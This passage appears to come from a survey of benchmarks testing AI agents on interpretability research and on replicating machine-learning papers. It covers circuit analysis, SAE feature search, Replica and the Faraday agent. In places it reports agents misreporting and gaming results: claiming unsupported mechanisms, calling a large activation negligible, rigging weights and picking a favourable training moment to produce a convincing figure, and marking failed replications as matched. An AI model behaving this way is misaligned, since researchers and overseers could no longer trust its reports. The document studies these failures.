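| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25% | 23% | 24% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Task accuracy fell by between 1 and 14 points when validation was removed. GPT-5.4's three-point drop amounts to two or three of the 84 circuits. Accuracy fell most for Claude and Gemini, the two models whose code usually ran, which suggests that causal tests improve the answers when the agent manages to carry them out. But even these two kept more than four-fifths of their task accuracy and their description quality without any causal tests.

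Neither variant removes both stages, so the results don't show how far an agent can get with only the examples and the component names.

A comparison with Claude Code comes close to answering this. Khan and colleagues gave it the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same information for 31 of the circuits, but let it work as it liked. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of about 77%. They then read through what it had done:

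- In 15 cases it carried out a causal intervention.
- In 12 cases it relied only on observations, such as activations and attention patterns.
- In 4 cases it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

In more than half of the cases, Claude Code gave an explanation of a model's internal workings without any causal evidence for it. HyVE scored higher on the tags and descriptions of individual components, so its structured procedure had some benefit that task accuracy did not reflect. But as with Haklay and colleagues' one-shot baseline, a reader could not have told from the final answers alone which system had done the research.

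Khan and colleagues argue that an explanation needs a causal test even if it later turns out to be correct. On the benchmark, the answer key reveals when an untested explanation is false. A new circuit has no answer key, so the agent's experiments are the only way to tell a finding from a good guess. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible to reviewers of an agent's work.

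### The arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tested whether the results carry over to an ordinary language model, using a circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had found that the model handles prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" in three phases. In the first 15 layers, the positions do not need to exchange information about the particular numbers. The last position collects all three numbers in the next two layers, then computes the sum on its own in the remaining layers. A version of the model restricted to this pattern kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. A similar restriction reduced performance on word problems about cookies to almost nothing, so the pattern does not cover everything that Llama does with numbers.

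Khan and colleagues selected ten components and ran their own interventions on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly to establish each component's role. This answer key comes from experts' experiments, like the keys for the six published circuits, and one of the key's authors, Ziyu Yao, also worked on the original study. Mamidanna and colleagues published after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary models, so those models are unlikely to have recalled the findings. In the table, A, B and C are the three numbers. The last column shows how often the right sum ranked among the top five tokens for an MLP, or the top three for a head, when the logit lens was applied to the component's own output.

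| Component | Role in the answer key | Model's accuracy without it | Right sum visible in logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A to the last position | 19% | |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B | 37% | |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C | 75% | |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 98% | |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | No drop | |
| MLP 20 | Prepares the sum | 74% | 5% |
| MLP 29 | Redundant | 100% | 39% |
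| MLP 31 | Redundant | 99% | 57% |
| Head 26.3 | Redundant | 100% | 39% |
| Head 28.18 | Redundant | 100% | 46% |

The last four components are decoys. The logit lens often finds the right sum in their output, but removing any one of them has little or no effect on the model's performance. By those late layers the answer is already in the residual stream, so a component can write something that resembles it without having computed it. The signal can also be unspecific, as in MLP 31, which raises the scores of A + B and of the three separate numbers almost as much as the score of the right sum. The lens can also miss a component that matters. It finds almost nothing in MLP 20, but removing MLP 20 reduces the number of correct answers by a quarter.

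Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority decided.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had been the best of the four at naming the task in the benchmark, and level with Claude at describing components. Khan and colleagues attribute its collapse to a habit of treating positional patterns and logit-lens signals as causes. The benchmark could hardly have exposed this habit. Every component on its lists contributes to the output, so an agent is always right to assume that what it observes matters.

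HyVE's standard instructions may have made the error more likely. They include the statement that the listed components are causally relevant, which was false or misleading for the decoys if Khan and colleagues kept it for Llama. But that statement cannot explain the whole result. There are only four decoys, so Gemini must also have been wrong about at least three of the other six components.

Claude's work on head 16.1 shows that validation can reveal a head's role when attention patterns cannot. The agent saw that the head attends to C and proposed that it is the main carrier of that number. It ablated the head, found no drop in accuracy and rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup, whose ablation would have an effect only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 were also ablated. It ablated all three, and accuracy fell well below the level with only the other two ablated.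 In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, adding head 16.1 to the ablation lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

The backup heads are also a reason to be careful with the word "redundant", since head 15.31 looks nearly useless until head 15.3 is removed. Some of the decoys might matter too if several late components failed together. An agent that gave them a small role in the answer would then be less wrong than its mark suggests. These results cover only ten components of one circuit, which is too few to rank the three models with any confidence.

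### Later systems and newer models

Other research groups have since changed the harness. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent checks the experiments, GPT-5.4 adds a review, and faulty hypotheses and faulty experiments go back to different agents. The system also includes 32 ready-made interpretability methods, which should help with the programming errors that held GPT-5.4 back in HyVE. *Circuit Oracle* tests agents by what they can do with an explanation. In one task, researchers train a model to keep a secret, and the agent has to find it by following a graph of how the model's features influence one another. This test also has a known answer, because the researchers planted the secret, and a vague description would not pass it.

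Newer models have appeared since Khan and colleagues ran their test, and they could score quite differently on the same circuits. Crashing code is probably the easiest weakness for a better model to fix. A rerun would be cheap, since the original test cost $34 to $148 per model, and the circuits' answer key is available on Hugging Face. But because the key is public, future models may have it in their training data. The frac_prevs program was already the main example in Lindner and colleagues' 2023 paper, so today's models may already have been trained on descriptions of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by compiling new programs, which is much easier than finding new circuits in a language model.

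## Finding sparse-autoencoder features that experts had already identified

The agents in the two circuit studies received a list of components and had to say what each one does. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent instead receives a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). (The first author is Yuqiao Tan, not the Chenhao Tan quoted earlier.) The SAE is from the Gemma Scope collection and reads the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 chat model from Google. Each concept already has a reference feature, which the researchers call the expert feature, so the agent has to re-derive an earlier choice.

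The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, gardening advice, tax filing and clinical symptoms. Three appear twice, once at layer 9 and once at layer 20. The agent has no internet access and only one research tool. The agent sends it up to 64 texts of its own, and the tool returns either the most active features on each text or the activations and ranks of features the agent names. The agent cannot test a candidate feature by steering with it before submitting an answer. Recall of published results is less of a concern here than with the IOI circuit, because the agent would have to remember specific feature numbers, such as 41424 for Portuguese.

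### From the first probe to a submitted feature

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched for a Portuguese feature over eleven rounds. It began with eight Portuguese passages on different topics and asked for the 80 most active features on each. Feature 49607, which it eventually submitted, was on none of those lists. In the seventh round, it asked for the top 500 features on a larger set of texts, and it reported that 49607 appeared on nine of twelve Portuguese lists. It then compared candidates directly. The table shows the activations from its ninth round.

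| Text | 41424 (expert) | 68458 | 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English paragraph about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the first passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the first passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
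| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

Feature 68458 was the strongest on the first passage but did not activate on the restaurant request. The expert feature, which Sol could not identify as such, activated more on English text about Portuguese than on Portuguese text. Feature 49607 was weak, but it activated on both Portuguese texts and not on the English or Spanish ones. In the last round, Sol extended the word "Obrigado" into a long sentence, which raised feature 49607's activation from 1.01 to 8.48, while a list of Portuguese words reached only 2.58. Sol then submitted feature 49607 as its answer.

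This reasoning was sound, and Claude Opus 4.8 found the same weakness in the expert feature, which activated at 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil and 10.02 on a Portuguese one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 tested the feature on an English paragraph about Portugal, measured zero activation, and submitted the feature. Both texts that exposed the weakness mention Brazil and Kimi K3's paragraph does not, so the feature may respond to Brazil as well as to Portuguese.

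### Three scores

The rank score measures how prominent the submitted feature is compared with the expert feature. Let $r$ be a feature's average position in the dictionary over eight Portuguese test sentences, where position 1 is the most active. The expert feature averaged 13 and Sol's averaged 642.6:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times 13}{642.6 + 13} \approx 3.97$$

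The formula penalizes even small shortfalls heavily. A feature in position 26 instead of 13, out of 131,072, would score 67. An inactive feature gets the last position, so a feature that is inactive on just one of the eight sentences scores below 0.2.

The second score, separation, uses the same eight sentences and twelve controls. Eight controls are easy to confuse with the concept, such as a Spanish sentence or an English one about Portuguese grammar, and four are unrelated. This gives 96 pairs of one Portuguese sentence and one control. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the Portuguese sentence activates the feature more, with ties counting half. Claude Opus 4.8's feature got 92 of the 96 right:

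$$\text{Separation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1) = 100 \times \left(2 \times \tfrac{92}{96} - 1\right) \approx 91.7$$

Sol's feature and the expert feature both scored 100. But the expert feature's score depends on which controls the researchers chose. That score would fall to about 71 if they added the English paragraph and the French passage that the two agents wrote.

For the steering score, the researchers steer Gemma with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain gravity to a ten-year-old". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. It also rates an answer without steering and one steered in a random direction, and the researchers subtract the higher of those two averages. Sol's feature averaged 3.55 and the controls zero:

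$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \frac{3.55 - 0}{4} = 88.75$$

The expert feature scored 85.00 on steering. The overall score is the average of the separation, steering and rank scores, which is 64.24 for Sol's feature and 95.00 for the expert feature. Sol's feature separated the texts equally well and steered slightly better, so its lower overall score is due entirely to rank.

### Ten agents against the expert features

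Each agent worked on every task three times. The table gives the averages.

| | Overall | Rank | Separation | Steering | Steering, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 38.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 37.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 42.94 |
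| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 46.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 38.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 26.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 37.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 32.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 38.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 29.38 |

The top three are too close to rank, since the standard deviation of the overall score across runs was 1.87 for Kimi and 2.20 for Claude Sonnet 5. All ten agents can search a dictionary. Claude Opus 5 submitted the exact feature experts had identified in 25 of its 60 searches, which a random guess would almost never do. Writing more texts per search did not bring higher scores. Kimi averaged 39 and Sol averaged 115.

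The agents were less consistent than the averages suggest. They submitted the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model.

### Misread numbers, misleading formats and broken text

Tan and colleagues write that agents often misread their measurements, but they give examples rather than a count. In the clearest case, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its candidate feature scored 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English, and the agent submitted it anyway. The feature turned out to be inactive on two of the eight Portuguese test sentences.

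The researchers counted 27 of 60 searches in which Claude Opus 5 tested the expert feature and then chose another. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in nine searches, and in 21 others it never tested the expert feature, though the feature appeared in its search results. Skipping the test is a lapse in method, but rejecting the feature after testing it is not necessarily a mistake, as Sol's search shows.

GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that represents clinical symptoms, but the one it chose probably responds to the way doctors write up patients. The agent sensibly tested its candidates on text about hospital administration and pharmacology, and on a customer's complaint about a damaged product. Its final candidate still had an activation of 70.25 on the history of a married accountant with no symptoms. The agent described this activation as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered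 with the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma began "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

Steering also damaged the text. In 13 of the tasks, every agent chose a different feature from the experts' at least once. The judge marked 21% to 32% of the outputs from these features as broken, depending on the agent, and gave the outputs about 1 out of 4 for following the instruction. Neither problem affects the steering score. On real estate listings, Kimi chose a feature that broke 52.5% of the outputs, while the one Sol and Grok preferred broke 32.5%. The agents could not have known this, because their tool never showed them any generated text.

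Other searches went well. When searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate, 19127, with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a pet. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), correctly rejected it and submitted the expert feature. Tan and colleagues conclude that 19127 detects the letters "cat", but this label is probably too narrow. In Kimi's Portuguese search, also at layer 9, a feature with the same number had an activation of 35.33 on an English paragraph that is about a market and does not contain those letters.

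### Why a feature can detect a concept without producing it

The agents' features came within about six points of the expert features on separation but scored little more than half as high on steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains how a feature can do well on separation but poorly on steering. It distinguishes input features, which respond to something in the text so far, from output features, which make particular words more likely to come next.

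An input feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", because later layers use such a signal to predict what follows the word rather than to write the word itself. An output feature in layer 22 was not active on words about hair, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The logit-lens decoys in Llama's arithmetic circuit misled agents in a similar way, because the signals were readable but did not cause the model's output.

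Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer and found that features in the first half of Gemma 2 9B mostly detect patterns in the input, while those in the last third mostly affect the output. The model has 42 layers, so both layers in the benchmark lie in the first half. This makes steering harder for both agents and experts, but still possible, since three different layer-9 features turned Gemma's answers into Portuguese. Arad and colleagues' measure is based on whether particular words become more likely, so it may miss a feature that switches the language of the whole answer.

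The Portuguese task is a poor example of the gap, because the features that failed to steer were also poor detectors. In the run that Tan and colleagues examine most closely, the ten agents chose six different features. Three steered well, with scores above 84, and the other three scored zero. Separation scores, calculated from the published activations, were between about 40 and 46 for the three that failed and over 90 for the three that worked. Seven of the ten agents had chosen a feature that failed, and they would have seen the problem with better detection tests.

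Real estate is a better example. The feature that experts had identified separated listings from other texts perfectly but scored only 39.4 on steering. The feature that Sol and Grok chose separated them less well, at about 83, but scored 90.0 on steering.

Arad and colleagues check for this with a test that takes little compute. They amplify a feature once on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure whether the words associated with it become more likely. On layer 20 of the same Gemma model, keeping only features that did well on this test raised the average score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to choose them for steering.

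The best-of-three column in the table suggests how much such a check could help. If Grok had submitted whichever of its three choices steered best on each task, its score would have risen from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half the gap to the expert features' score. Some of that gain is luck, because picking the highest of three noisy scores inflates the result.

### How fair is the comparison?

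The expert features score 100 on rank by definition, although an agent can exceed 100 by finding a more prominent feature. Leaving rank out narrows the gap between agents and experts only slightly. The expert features then average 78.3 on the other two scores and Kimi averages 61.6, a gap of 17 points instead of 20. The order of the agents also changes, and Sol moves from seventh place to fifth, within two points of Kimi.

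The separation scores favour the experts more directly. Tan and colleagues took the cat feature from a steering preset on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. For concepts without a preset, the curation procedure used twelve texts to find candidate features and 20 more to check them. The separation scores were later computed on the same 20 texts, which the agents never saw. Part of the six-point gap may therefore come from choosing and grading the expert features on the same examples.

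The researchers also used a fixed steering strength for each expert feature but tuned the strength for each agent's feature. They tried five strengths, from half to one and a half times the expert's, on five separate prompts. They discarded strengths that produced broken text and kept the one that most often elicited keywords for the concept, choosing the weakest in a tie. If all five produced broken text, they could use weaker settings. This tuning could help the agents, but only their features had to pass the test for broken text. A feature that elicited no keywords at any strength would also enter the final test at the weakest acceptable setting. This may have happened to Luna's Portuguese feature, which the researchers tested at 80, half the expert feature's strength of 160.

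The steering strength needed to produce a response varies a lot between features. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36.

GPT-4o was the only grader. It rated every answer twice, and was supposed to judge whether the concept was present separately from whether the answer followed the instruction. For Sol's Portuguese feature, the two average ratings were identical on 19 of the 20 instructions, which suggests that one judgement influenced the other. An explanation of HTTP requests written in Portuguese got 2.5 for the presence of Portuguese, while a similar one from the expert feature got 4. Sol's lead of 3.75 points over the expert feature therefore means little. The zeros are more trustworthy, because an English answer is hard to mistake for a Portuguese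 one.

None of this is likely to explain the 26-point steering gap. Still, the expert features were not always the best available, since agents found real estate features that steered more than twice as strongly. The lack of a steering tool doesn't fully explain the agents' weaker results either, because the curation procedure that Tan and colleagues describe also relied on activations. However, somebody had to set the experts' steering strengths, so the curators may have seen some steered text.

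### Would the feature exist in another autoencoder?

SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so feature 41424 might have no counterpart in a retrained SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the angle between feature directions to match features across pairs of such SAEs. In an SAE for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features, the same number as in the benchmark's SAE, only 30% had a counterpart. In a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M, 42% did. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear label may still not recur.

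Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result from 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a tenth reappeared in almost none. These SAEs had only 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter matching rule, which compared both the directions an SAE uses to read activations and those it uses to rebuild them. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, which were somewhat more stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, with 60% to 62% of features in the stable group. None of these percentages applies directly to the benchmark's SAE.

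Stability also varied with the kind of feature. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. A feature for a whole language seems more likely to be stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. The three features that made Gemma write Portuguese may be one of several ways to divide the same region, in which case the question of which one is "the" Portuguese feature has no good answer.

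Finding feature 41424, like finding Goodfire's rRNA feature, shows only that an agent can search a given dictionary, not that Gemma represents Portuguese as a single unit. To test whether Gemma does, researchers could give the agent a second SAE and check whether the feature it picks there points in nearly the same direction. They would have to train the second SAE themselves, because Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed.

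## Replicating whole machine-learning papers

In the earlier tests, people had already chosen the circuit, concept or hypothesis, and had often written the tools. To replicate a whole paper, an agent has to work out what the paper claims, design the experiments, and fill any gaps in the description. Most of the papers in the tests below come from other branches of machine learning, and one study uses social science, so the results apply to interpretability mainly by analogy.

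### Removing the code one function at a time

In Kim and colleagues' AutoExperiment benchmark, an agent gets a paper and its code with some functions missing. It has to restore them and match every original result to within 5%. The agent also gets the command that runs the experiments, so it can debug its code before submitting. The benchmark covers four papers that other researchers had already replicated and 85 functions that their experiments need to run. These functions average 26 lines.

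| Model behind the agent | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five functions missing, most of the agents passed almost nothing. Much of the decline comes from multiplying the chances of getting each function right. An agent that fills in one function correctly 36.5% of the time would get two right about 13% of the time if its successes were independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got two right 9.6% of the time. These models are long outdated, but the same arithmetic applies to better ones. An agent that gets each piece right 90% of the time would finish a project of 20 independent pieces without a mistake only about 12% of the time.

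The one-function task hardly tests whether an agent can use a paper. GPT-4o could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code, so it passed 34.1% of these tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it. The paper became more important as more code was removed, and with four functions missing, the agent failed every task without the paper.

Repeated attempts helped if someone could tell which one was right. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when Kim and colleagues gave it five tries and used the answer key to pick the best. The gain was smaller when the model chose among its own attempts.

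Two of the four papers, which supply 47 of the 85 functions, are about explaining the decisions of image classifiers. They count as interpretability in a broad sense, though neither looks for circuits. The pass rates pool all four papers. Kim and colleagues also selected papers whose text closely matches their code, so the agents seldom had to work from a vague description.

### Grading a replication item by item

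*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gives an agent a machine-learning paper without its original code. The agent must write a codebase and run the experiments. For each of 20 papers, the benchmark's developers worked with the paper's authors to write a rubric that divides the replication into many small requirements. Some concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. An LLM judge marks each requirement, and the weighted marks add up to a score. An agent can therefore earn points for well-written code without replicating any of the paper's findings.

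The best agent at launch, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21% across the 20 papers, a score that is now outdated. One of those papers, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), is an interpretability study of how a type of training makes GPT-2 produce less toxic text. The average does not show how the agent did on that paper.

Writing rubrics with the original authors takes a lot of their time, which limits how many papers such a benchmark can include. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write the rubrics instead, and tested much newer agents.

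### One figure in one hour

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each, the agent must replicate one results figure. To prepare the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds each figure and its caption and blacks out the figure in the paper, and the researchers check its work by hand. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end GPU to run the experiment and submit a plot with a write-up. It may use the internet, but not to find the original paper or code derived from it. If the full experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

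Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of an axis. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, then has ten minutes to examine the agent's files and its record of the work, and can rerun the code. Unlike the agent, it sees the original figure. It gives a mark between 0 and 1 for each of five qualities and averages them:

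- how closely the new figure resembles the original,
- how well it supports the paper's claim,
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes,
- how well the agent used its time and computing power,
- whether it followed the rules and did not cheat.

One of the rubrics is for a figure from *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which trained a model on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. The model forgot the first group quickly and learned the second slowly. An agent that trains a public model on unrelated text gets 0 for implementation. An agent gets about half marks if it measures accuracy but not confidence in wrong answers, which the paper measures. It can get full marks with a smaller model and fewer people.

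Of the tasks Falck and colleagues describe, this one is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. The figure shows the model's errors but not which components cause them, and none of the papers they name is a circuit or feature study. The agents had the most trouble with papers on language models, which suggests that interpretability papers would not be easy either. But Falck and colleagues suspect that large experiments are hard partly because an agent must decide how to shrink them. Many circuit analyses would fit into the hour at full size, so agents would not face that difficulty.

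Blacking out the figure hides the numbers, but the rest of the paper usually states the conclusion, so an agent can still steer towards the expected result. In one task, the agents had to train a small network to produce a regular pattern, and at first the training failed. The Codex agent then chose starting weights and added training objectives that pushed the network towards the pattern, and plotted the results from a favourable moment in training. A figure made this way could look right without showing that the published method works.

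### Training Faraday

Falck and colleagues used Replica to train Faraday, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Faraday's instructions forbid it to write code, so it plans the experiments and delegates the programming to Codex, a coding agent with a far larger model. It then reads the results and decides what to do next. In the task where training had failed, Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and had it find a training procedure that worked.

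The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to high scores more likely:

1. Faraday attempts the same task eight times.
2. The judge scores each attempt. In the later stages of training it did so three times, and the researchers took the average.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the other seven. If an attempt scores 0.7 and the others average 0.5, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in that attempt more likely.
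4. The judge also estimates which steps of the attempt mattered most, and those steps get more of the credit.

The last step turned out to be necessary. When the researchers removed it late in the training, Faraday's scores collapsed after about 50 rounds.

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held back 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and chemistry. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the held-back tasks 60% of the time. Its average score on those tasks was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. They also report 73%, but that figure comes from the tasks Faraday was trained on.

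Faraday used GPT-5.5 as its coding agent in these tests, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 shows what the trained supervisor adds. Supervision helped only after the small model was trained for it. Before training, the small model with the same coding agent scored lowest of all the systems tested.

### How far to trust the judge

Inherent, which developed Faraday, ran the evaluation itself and used the same kind of judge that had scored Faraday during training. The rival systems had not been trained with this judge. To test whether knowing the judge's criteria was enough to score well, Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback. Codex barely improved. This makes it less likely that Faraday merely learned the judge's criteria, but training can exploit a judge's biases in ways that written instructions cannot.

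The judge's agreement with people therefore matters. In the first of two studies, 19 researchers who had a PhD or were working towards one ranked six attempts at a task from best to worst, without knowing which model had made them. Falck and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Rubric judge and itself, run twice | 0.66 |
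| Two people | 0.30 |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 |
| Simpler judge without task-specific rubrics, and people | 0.15 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.19 means that the judge and a person ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Two people agreed on about 65% of pairs. The researchers had chosen the ten tasks on which their two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. When the two judges ranked a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.109). The data show that the judge is consistent and agrees with people somewhat better than chance on hard cases, which is weaker than Falck and colleagues' claim that it reliably captures human taste.

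The second study tested whether people also prefer Faraday. They ranked it above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. But every comparison came from a case where the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead, by at least 0.2 on its scale. The result therefore can't show that people would prefer Faraday on average, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

They also asked the people who wrote four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's work. One liked a "nice and clever toy task design", while another thought the problem Faraday chose was probably too easy. Any scaled-down replication has this difficulty, since an easier problem can make a method look better or worse than it is.

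Nearly all the papers in Replica are well regarded, and Falck and colleagues assume that the papers' results are sound. They do not treat Faraday's failures as evidence against the papers, because Faraday also failed to replicate some results they are confident are correct. They note that a larger collection would inevitably include results that do not replicate, so it would need judges that can recognise such results and agents that report them honestly.

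A smaller experiment came close to testing such honesty. Claude rewrote ten tasks so that the paper made a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. One altered paper claims that a correction in Adam, a standard training algorithm, is unnecessary, although the original found that training becomes unstable without it. An honest experiment should contradict the altered paper, but Falck and colleagues used the tasks to compare total scores, not to count how often the agents noticed such contradictions. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of 20 rewritten tasks, which comprised these ten and ten others that kept the original claim but changed the data. However, nobody had checked whether the judge agreed with people on tasks of this kind.

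### When the agent chooses what to replicate

Without a rubric that specifies what a replication must contain, the agent has to decide. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) presents a workflow that makes the agent write these decisions down. The agent first lists the claims of the paper it is replicating as "targets" and records how it will judge each one. It then works on one target at a time. To mark a target as matched, it needs a recorded run, a link from the output to the code and the relevant passage of the paper, a comparison with the published result, and a place in the final report. Software outside the agent checks that these records exist and that the agent has not copied a figure from the paper. The project counts as complete only when every target is matched.

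This addresses a common failure, agents stopping halfway and claiming to have finished. Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow with GPT-5.4 on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. (Bilionis co-wrote one of them, PIFT.) The agent attempted each paper three times, working from the paper without the original code. All twelve runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 targets.

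| Paper | Subject | Targets in each run | Claims judged by the same type of rule in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | Inferring physical fields, with uncertainty | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| PINN-I | Solving equations with neural networks | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
| PINN-II | Estimating the coefficients of equations | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |
| SINDy | Discovering equations from data | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |

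The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the agent wrote the list of targets it was scored on. One run on PIFT had 25 targets because it counted the panels of a figure separately, and one on PINN-II had 15 because it included claims from an appendix. The other two PINN-II runs left those claims out and also scored 100%, since a claim that is not on the list cannot count as a failure. At the end, the workflow has the agent compare its list with the paper and add or explain anything missing, but this check also relies on the agent's own judgement.

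The agent also decided what counts as a match. It sometimes treated the same claim as numerical in one run, requiring the result to fall within a tolerance, and as structural in another, requiring only the right overall pattern. Recording the rule in advance stops the agent from relaxing it after a bad result, but the agent can still choose a lenient rule at the start.

Hans and Bilionis independently checked 39 results against their own thresholds, which they based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Of these, 37 passed and two failed, though the agent had marked both failures as matched. One was a solution of the Schrödinger equation with an error of 4.8%, against a threshold of 1%. The other was a coefficient in the equations of fluid flow that was off by 16.4%, against a threshold of 10%.

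Even results that passed varied widely between runs. In three runs, the error in one coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all below the 10% threshold. The largest error was about 500 times the smallest. The papers often leave out details such as the random seeds and the exact training samples, so a replication cannot be expected to match their numbers exactly. A single run would not have shown how much the result depends on such details.

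The choice of targets would matter at least as much when replicating a circuit. In the IOI replication described earlier, the agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it would have failed a target such as "the circuit keeps most of the performance". But if the target had been "the circuit contains heads that attend to names", it might have passed, and the project's completion record would have looked perfect. In a fairer test, someone other than the agent would set the targets and tolerances before the run.

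All twelve runs used the workflow, so the study does not show how much better it works than an ordinary prompt. Three of the papers are also widely known and date from 2016 and 2017, so GPT-5.4's training data very likely included code for their methods.

### Hiding the results and tracing the errors

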